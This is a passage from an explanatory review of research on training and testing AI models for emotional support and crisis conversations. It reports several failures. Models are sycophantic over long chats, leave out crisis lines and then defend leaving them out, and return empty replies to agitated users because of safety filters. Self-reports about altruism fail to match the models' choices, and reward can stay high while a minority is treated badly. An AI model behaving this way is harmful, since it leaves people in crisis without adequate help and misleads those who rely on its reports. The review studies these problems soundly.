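Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared the new simulator's conversations with those of three earlier simulators. They chose the new simulator 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the comparison, for natural language, authenticity and psychological plausibility. However, it is still hard to control. Its simulated users scored an average of only 0.55 out of 1 for matching the requested profile, and did worst on traits such as resistance and disclosure.

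Heo and colleagues then used the new simulator to test seven support models, five of which had been fine-tuned on support or counselling conversations. With two of the older simulators, all seven got similarly high scores for support skills. With the new one, scores fell sharply and the ranking changed. The models apologised repeatedly when simulated users resisted, and kept asking questions when they said little.

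Two clinical psychology students rated 60 of the conversations from 1 to 5 to check whether the low scores only reflected the language-model judge's bias against conversations with unhappy users. The students' scores were lower with the new simulator than with an older one, by 0.9 points for comforting, 1.6 for suggestions and 1.9 for informativeness. On most skills, their scores dropped more than the judge's did. This is good evidence that support models do worse with difficult users, but it comes from comparing two simulators, so it can't show how often real people are that difficult.

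Other work has found similar differences between simulated and real people. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), a simulated client described relatable worries but lacked the ambiguity, resistance and irregularity of real distress. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that a common training method, which conditions simulated shoppers on a fixed description of the whole conversation, makes them talk for longer than people do.

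A simulator can also match the average behaviour of real users without matching their variety. If half of all people are always polite and half never are, a simulator that is polite in every second message gets the average right but doesn't behave like any real person. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore compares the whole spread of behaviour among real and simulated users. This matters for training because a model can treat a small group badly while its average reward stays high, as Williams and colleagues' experiment with the 2% showed.

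One of two remedies developers have tried is to write stricter instructions for the simulated users. *EIBench* (2026) tells them not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly. Their anger or trust can change by only 1 or 2 points after a generic acknowledgement, and by 6 to 8 points only after a reply that really shifts their stance. This makes the simulated users harder to please, but real people may be hard to please in different ways.

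The other remedy is to train simulators on data from real people. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses the human side of real conversations, along with people's reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the answer. Those reports could help with someone like Anna, because a simulator would learn very little from her "it's fine" without her reason for writing it.

Even a more realistic simulator won't automatically train a better model, as RLVER's results with more reserved simulated users suggest.

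### What deployed chatbots do in a crisis

OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained their models for conversations with people in distress, but neither has published enough to show which part of the training works. OpenAI described its work with more than 170 clinicians in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). On a difficult set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, it reported that 91% of the updated GPT-5's responses met its standards, compared with 77% before the update. OpenAI says it trained the model further, but it doesn't describe the data or the reward.

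Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) is a little more specific. It describes reinforcement learning that rewards appropriate answers, based on human preferences and Anthropic's idea of the character its model, Claude, should have. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic doesn't say whether the training used simulated users. Each company also graded its own models against its own standard.

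*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), an outside test that covers more models, evaluated 25 of them on 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. A language model drafted a separate rubric for each conversation, and the experts then reworded 88.5% of the criteria and added many of their own. Three language models judge each reply, and its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%.

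The table gives the median and the best score for each kind of criterion.

| What the reply should do | Median (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Give the right resources | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| Offer steps to reduce the distress | 46.0 | 74.6 |
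| Say that it isn't a clinician | 8.3 | 84.6 |

Models did well at avoiding harm but much less well at helping. Several met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for reducing distress. Rewarding models for sounding caring could raise their compassion scores without changing their scores for reducing distress.

Models often recognised a crisis but didn't respond completely. Rein and colleagues found that models missed at least one action to do with resources in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognising the crisis. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

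A reply can direct someone to help and still count as a miss, so the result doesn't mean that a third of people in crisis got no referral. If Anna writes that she can't see a reason to go on, a reply that urges her to call someone she trusts but leaves out the crisis line the rubric asks for is a miss. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the misses and found that 94.5% of the conversations included some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. In 8%, the conversation included no route adequate to the danger.

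Most failures occurred even though the model could tell a complete reply from an incomplete one. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models their own failed reply next to one that met the criterion, and asked which was the better message to send. In 85% of failures, weighted by importance, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what the criterion was, but didn't prefer that reply when not told. When the missing item was a resource, the model's explanation defended leaving it out 39.4% of the time.

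If a language model that judges replies during a support model's training has the same preference, it will reward replies that leave out the crisis line, and training will make them more common. The preference may not always be wrong, since Rein and colleagues leave it to clinicians to decide which reply is better.

DistressBench is also biased towards long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and correcting for length would move it from first place to seventh. Someone in crisis may not read a reply that long. However, the correction may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or writing out a safety plan adds words.

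The conversations are written simulations in which the user's messages stay the same whatever the model replies, and nearly all have one or three user messages. Models seem to do worse in longer conversations, though the evidence is limited. People trying to provoke failures held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 18 of the conversations contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

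Safety filters can make a model's responses to distress worse even when its training hasn't failed. One deployed model in DistressBench returned an empty reply in 34.2% of the conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would give every empty reply the highest score.

### People who use a chatbot, and people who would rather not

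The best-known trial with patients tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Scores on a depression questionnaire fell by about 6 points with Therabot and about 3 on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

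Unlike the methods in the first table, Therabot has outcomes for real users. But it learned by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that mental health experts wrote. Its training used no simulated user and no reward for improving anyone's mood, so its success can't show that such a reward works. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, some or all of the benefit may have come from getting any attention at all, or from expecting to get better, rather than from Therabot's skill. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which doesn't happen for most chatbot users.

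An equivalent trial of RLVER or CARE would give one group the trained model and another the untrained one, with the same instructions and supervision. Researchers would then ask people in both groups how they were doing some weeks later. Without the group using the untrained model, good results might only show that talking to any polite chatbot helps.

People may not want a chatbot's support even if it helps. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger discuss experiments in which people rated empathetic replies by AI more highly than replies by humans. The AI replies made them feel more heard, cared for and validated. AI replies usually got higher ratings even in a study where trained crisis responders wrote the human replies. Yet when people could choose who would respond, they tended to choose a human.

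Wenger mentions a theory that empathy matters partly because the effort it takes shows that the other person is important to us. The ratings don't fit this theory neatly, because people thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies. He adds that it's unclear whether they believed this or were answering as if the AI were a person.

The gap between ratings and choices weakens the case for treating a rater's preference as the final test. The raters who preferred CARE's replies were judging only text. Anna might well prefer a somewhat clumsier reply from her sister to a better-worded one from a model, and a score for the text alone would not measure that. But the experiments made people choose between a human and an AI, and when nobody else is awake, the alternative to a chatbot may be no reply at all.

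### Whether care spreads to other conduct

For training in care to make AI systems safer, it has to affect more than how they console people. Ideally, a model that has learned to comfort Anna would also be more honest with her and less willing to help someone defraud her. Warmth training has sometimes had the opposite effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that it raised models' error rates.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this kind of spread on a large scale. They started with 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. They trained separate copies of four open models on individual values and compared results for 49 of the values. They trained each copy either by supervised fine-tuning on replies that expressed the value or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes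 the better of two replies more probable relative to the worse one.

They tested each copy on scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, 11,188 in all. If $a$ is how often the original model's actions fit a second value and $a'$ is how often the trained copy's do, the effect on that value is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

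Suppose a model chooses the honest action in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it on compassion raises this to 70%, $G$ is 0.25, because the rate has risen by a quarter of the distance to 100%. If the rate instead falls to 45%, $G$ is -0.25, because it has lost a quarter of its original value.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with the actual effect. The best methods compared the model's internal activity on replies that supported or opposed each value, and reached a correlation of 0.45. No similarity measure could do much better than 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on compassion might affect honesty more than the reverse.

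Two values that sound alike, such as kindness and respect, won't necessarily rise together, so a developer would have to check. The correlation measures only how predictable the spread is, not its size or whether it does any good. The experiments also used examples and preferences, not rewards from simulated people, so they don't show what a model learns about honesty while learning to raise Anna's emotion score.

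*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested whether 24 models' descriptions of their own altruism match their choices. The models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest, rated statements about their own altruism, and made 17 choices between a selfish option and an altruistic one. On average, they rated themselves at 77.5% of the altruism scale and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

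Neither the word associations (correlation 0.22) nor the self-ratings (correlation 0.36) significantly predicted the choices. With only 24 models, the true correlation for self-ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.66, and Andric acknowledges that the study was too small to rule out a moderate link. The result is a reason not to rely on models' self-reports, but it doesn't prove that those reports are worthless.

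The comparison of 77.5% with 65.6% is even weaker. The first is a position on a rating scale and the second is a share of choices, so they need not match even in a perfectly consistent model. The choices were also framed as advice to a friend. In one, the friend sees a stranger drowning and can wait for help or swim out. In another, the friend can keep $100 or donate all of it. A model that advises waiting for help or keeping the money may be putting the friend's interests first.

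A better test of trained care would give a model the same choices before and after training, where the model has to give up something to benefit someone else, as in Tennant and colleagues' games. The test would also have to vary the labels and payoffs, to check whether the model is only cooperating out of habit.
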